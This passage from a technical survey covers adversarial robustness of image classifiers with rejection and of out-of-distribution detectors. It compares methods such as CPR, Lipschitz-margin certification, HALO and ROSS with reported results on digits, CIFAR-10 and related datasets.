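To build such a system, they start from a classifier without rejection and reject every input within δε of its decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. (Here δ is a fraction, not the feature distance in Proposition 3.1.) If the system rejects an input within αε of x, then x is within (α + δ)ε of the decision boundary. If it accepts an input within ε of x but mislabels it, that input lies more than δε beyond the boundary, so x is within (1 − δ)ε of it. The system therefore succeeds on every x that the original classifier labels correctly throughout a radius of

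max((α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε)

The two terms are equal when δ = (1 − α)/2, and the required radius is then at its smallest, (1 + α)ε/2. With α = 1/2, for example, the strip has a half-width of ε/4, and the original classifier must be correct out to 3ε/4. The system correctly labels every input changed by up to ε/2, and either correctly labels or rejects inputs changed by more than that, up to ε.

Tramèr's argument extends to this case and gives the same radius, though this extension is a short calculation, not a published result. If a system has a gap of αε, some accepted input is closer to z than x is, so the search radius can shrink to (1 − α)ε/2. The resulting classifier is correct within (1 + α)ε/2 of x. A wider gap therefore requires a better underlying classifier, and at α = 1 the advantage of rejection disappears.

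The rejection strip lies between known classes and does not surround the data. If a deer's features are deep inside the region for "car", small changes do not alter the label, and the system accepts the deer as a car. The method therefore cannot replace an outlier detector.

### Testing for consistent labels

The practical version is called consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR). It starts with an adversarially trained classifier. For each new input, it takes a few gradient steps within a small radius to look for a change that alters the predicted label, and rejects the input if it finds one. This is an approximate form of Tramèr's reverse construction. Chen and colleagues chose the radius so that CPR rejected about 1% of the correctly classified digits and 5% of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 photographs.

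They attacked each system in several ways and kept the worst result for each image. The table gives the share of images on which an attack succeeded, with limits of 0.3 for digits and 8/255 for CIFAR-10:

| Method | Digits, no gap | Digits, gap of 5% of ε | CIFAR-10, no gap | CIFAR-10, gap of 5% of ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT | 16.8% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 100% |
| Adversarial training, rejecting low confidence | 8.4% | 8.5% | 50.0% | 50.1% |
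| Adversarial training with CPR | 3.9% | 3.9% | 43.3% | 43.3% |

Requiring even a small gap completely changes the assessment of CCAT but barely affects the other two methods. Attacks on CPR still succeed on more than two-fifths of the CIFAR-10 photographs. With perturbations of up to 16/255, the best version of CPR fails on 78% of the photographs, compared with 85% for the best earlier method.

A gap of 5% of 8/255 is less than half of one brightness step, so these columns do not show whether CPR leaves much room before rejection. Chen and colleagues also used a sliding penalty of (1 − r/ε)² for rejecting a change of size r, so a rejection at half of ε is penalised a quarter as much as a wrong label. On CIFAR-10, CPR still had the lowest loss, 0.44 compared with 0.50 for the best alternative. On digits, it did worse than several earlier methods because it rejected images with large changes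 that those methods labelled correctly.

### Certified rejection and its cost

A Lipschitz constant allows a test that takes less computation than Tramèr's search. Let M be the most that the difference between any two logits can change per unit of change in the input. If the original label was correct, the wrong class had a lower logit than the correct class before the attack. After a change of at most ε, the wrong class's logit can exceed the correct class's by at most Mε. A detector that rejects every input whose largest logit exceeds the second largest by Mε or less therefore catches every successful attack within ε.

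Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) base their detectors on this argument in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. Provable bounds on M for ordinary networks are usually far too high, so they estimate a local value for each input. The certificate holds only where this estimate is high enough. With an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every successful attack in the tests, and 62% to 82% of the attacks also met the conditions for a certificate.

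Many unperturbed photographs also have small leads. At a Euclidean limit of 0.5, one detector rejected 93.6% of them. Adversarial training enlarged the leads and lowered the rejection rate to 32.2%, while the detector still caught at least 99% of the attacks. A system that must also leave a gap of αε needs larger leads, above (1 + α)Mε on unperturbed inputs. This is because a change of αε can reduce the lead without changing the label.

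### Measured distances between classes

A gap is possible only if the classes are far enough apart. If inputs within αε of a car must get the label "car", and no input within ε of a truck may get that label, then cars and trucks must be at least (1 + α)ε apart.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured such distances. For each image, they found the nearest training image of another class, taking the largest difference in any one pixel value as the distance. These are the smallest distances they found:

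| Data | Usual ε | Between training images | From test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Part of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures for house numbers leave out three training images, of 73,257, that were either duplicates with conflicting labels or very noisy. The ImageNet images also included a few duplicates and noisy images.

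For the CIFAR-10 training images, a distance of 0.212 allows ε up to 0.212 with no gap, 0.141 with α = 1/2 and 0.106 with α = 1. Even 0.106 is more than three times the usual limit. A distance-based classifier like the one described earlier is correct anywhere within half the distance between classes. Yang and colleagues therefore conclude that robustness need not reduce accuracy on these datasets, and they attribute the lost accuracy to current training methods. Robust training produced smoother networks, but these did much better on training images than on new ones. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, reduced that difference.

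This is good evidence that a margin between known classes is possible under small attacks. It does not show that the whole distributions are separate, since rarer images from different classes could lie closer together than any in the samples. Yang and colleagues also did not measure distances from known classes to semantic outliers, which limit a detector's margin.

The measurements are also of little use for predicting how a classifier handles ordinary corruption. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 would almost certainly change at least one of a CIFAR-10 photograph's 3,072 values by more than 0.106, which would put the photograph outside the guaranteed region. The classifier may still label it correctly, because random noise rarely points in the most damaging direction.

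### Moving outliers towards the training data

An attacker can also start with a deer and alter the photograph until the detector accepts it. If ID inputs and outliers can each move by ε, the distance between them can shrink by 2ε. For an energy detector, the two-distance condition becomes

Lε ≤ |η| < L(r − ε)

with r taken before the attack, and both r and L measured in the same space as ε. A suitable margin exists only if r > 2ε. If the detector must also accept snowy cars at distance δ, and an attacker can perturb those as well, r has to exceed δ + 2ε.

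*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) shows why training has to include both perturbed ID points and perturbed outliers. Its two-dimensional example has two known classes and two groups of outliers, placed far enough apart for a perfect solution to exist. A network trained on perturbed ID points still accepted some perturbed outliers, and one trained on perturbed outliers still rejected some perturbed ID points. Only training on both kinds gave correct boundaries.

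Their full method adds to Outlier Exposure a penalty on any change in the classifier's predictions when an attacker perturbs an input of either kind. A further term discourages the network from keeping the same label far beyond ε, because an excessive margin between classes lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs. The table gives the AUROC with CIFAR-10 as ID data, CIFAR-100 as outliers and a limit of 8/255:

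| Perturbed inputs | Outlier Exposure | ATOM | HALO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| ID data only | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Outliers only | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Both | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.49 |

ATOM, which perturbs only the outliers during training, offers some protection against attacks in one direction but almost none in the other. HALO is much more robust but less accurate without an attack. When the attacker perturbs both in-distribution inputs and outliers, HALO's AUROC falls to about 0.5, no better than chance. On house numbers, which are easier to tell from CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.95 without an attack and 0.62 with both perturbed.

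Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, report a much higher figure for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their method creates artificial outliers by sampling unlikely points around the ID features, then adds a layer based on a differential equation and trained to make small disturbances to the features die away. When both ID and OOD inputs were perturbed, detection rose from 37.8% for earlier methods to 80.1%, apparently measured as AUROC. That is almost as high as HALO's result without an attack, but the two experiments differ in their training and attacks, so the figures are not directly comparable. Because the layer damps disturbances, it may also weaken the gradients that guide an attack. Worst-case detection could therefore be lower than reported, although Mirzaei and Mathis did use several strong attacks.

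### Protecting an existing detector

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, leave the network unchanged. Their method, ROSS, makes 25 noisy copies of an input and takes the median of their scores. If the median indicates a familiar input, ROSS adds a bonus, which is larger when the 25 scores are closer together. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and outliers perturbed by up to 8/255, the ordinary energy score had an average AUROC of 0.03 over six collections. ROSS raised it to 0.51.

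The amount of noise controls a trade-off. These results use a different base score, calculated from the softmax probabilities:

| Standard deviation of the noise | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, outliers perturbed by up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Stoica and colleagues recommend a noise level of 0.1 and say it does minimal harm to detection on unperturbed inputs, but FPR95 without an attack is 46% at that level, compared with 32% at the lowest level. Most of their attacks targeted the base score and ignored the smoothing. When they designed an attack for ROSS itself, it lowered the AUROC by about three points less than the standard attack did. The strongest possible attack on ROSS would do at least as much damage as the standard one, so the attack they designed did not find the worst case.

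Adapting the attack to the defence made more difference in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025), which tests a detector of faults in industrial images. An attack adapted to every part of the defence usually lowered the results by five to ten points more than a standard attack. Under the adapted attack, the detector's AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.67 on three datasets.

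A proven limit on false alarms for ID data does not prevent an attacker from hiding outliers. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests a detector that has such a limit and updates itself during use. The attack moved each outlier part of the way towards its nearest ID neighbour in feature space. Moving outliers a quarter of the distance reduced the share detected from 61.5% to 21.6%, and moving them three-quarters of the distance reduced it to 0.4%. The limit held throughout, and the average false-alarm rate fell slightly, from 5.8% to 4.5%.
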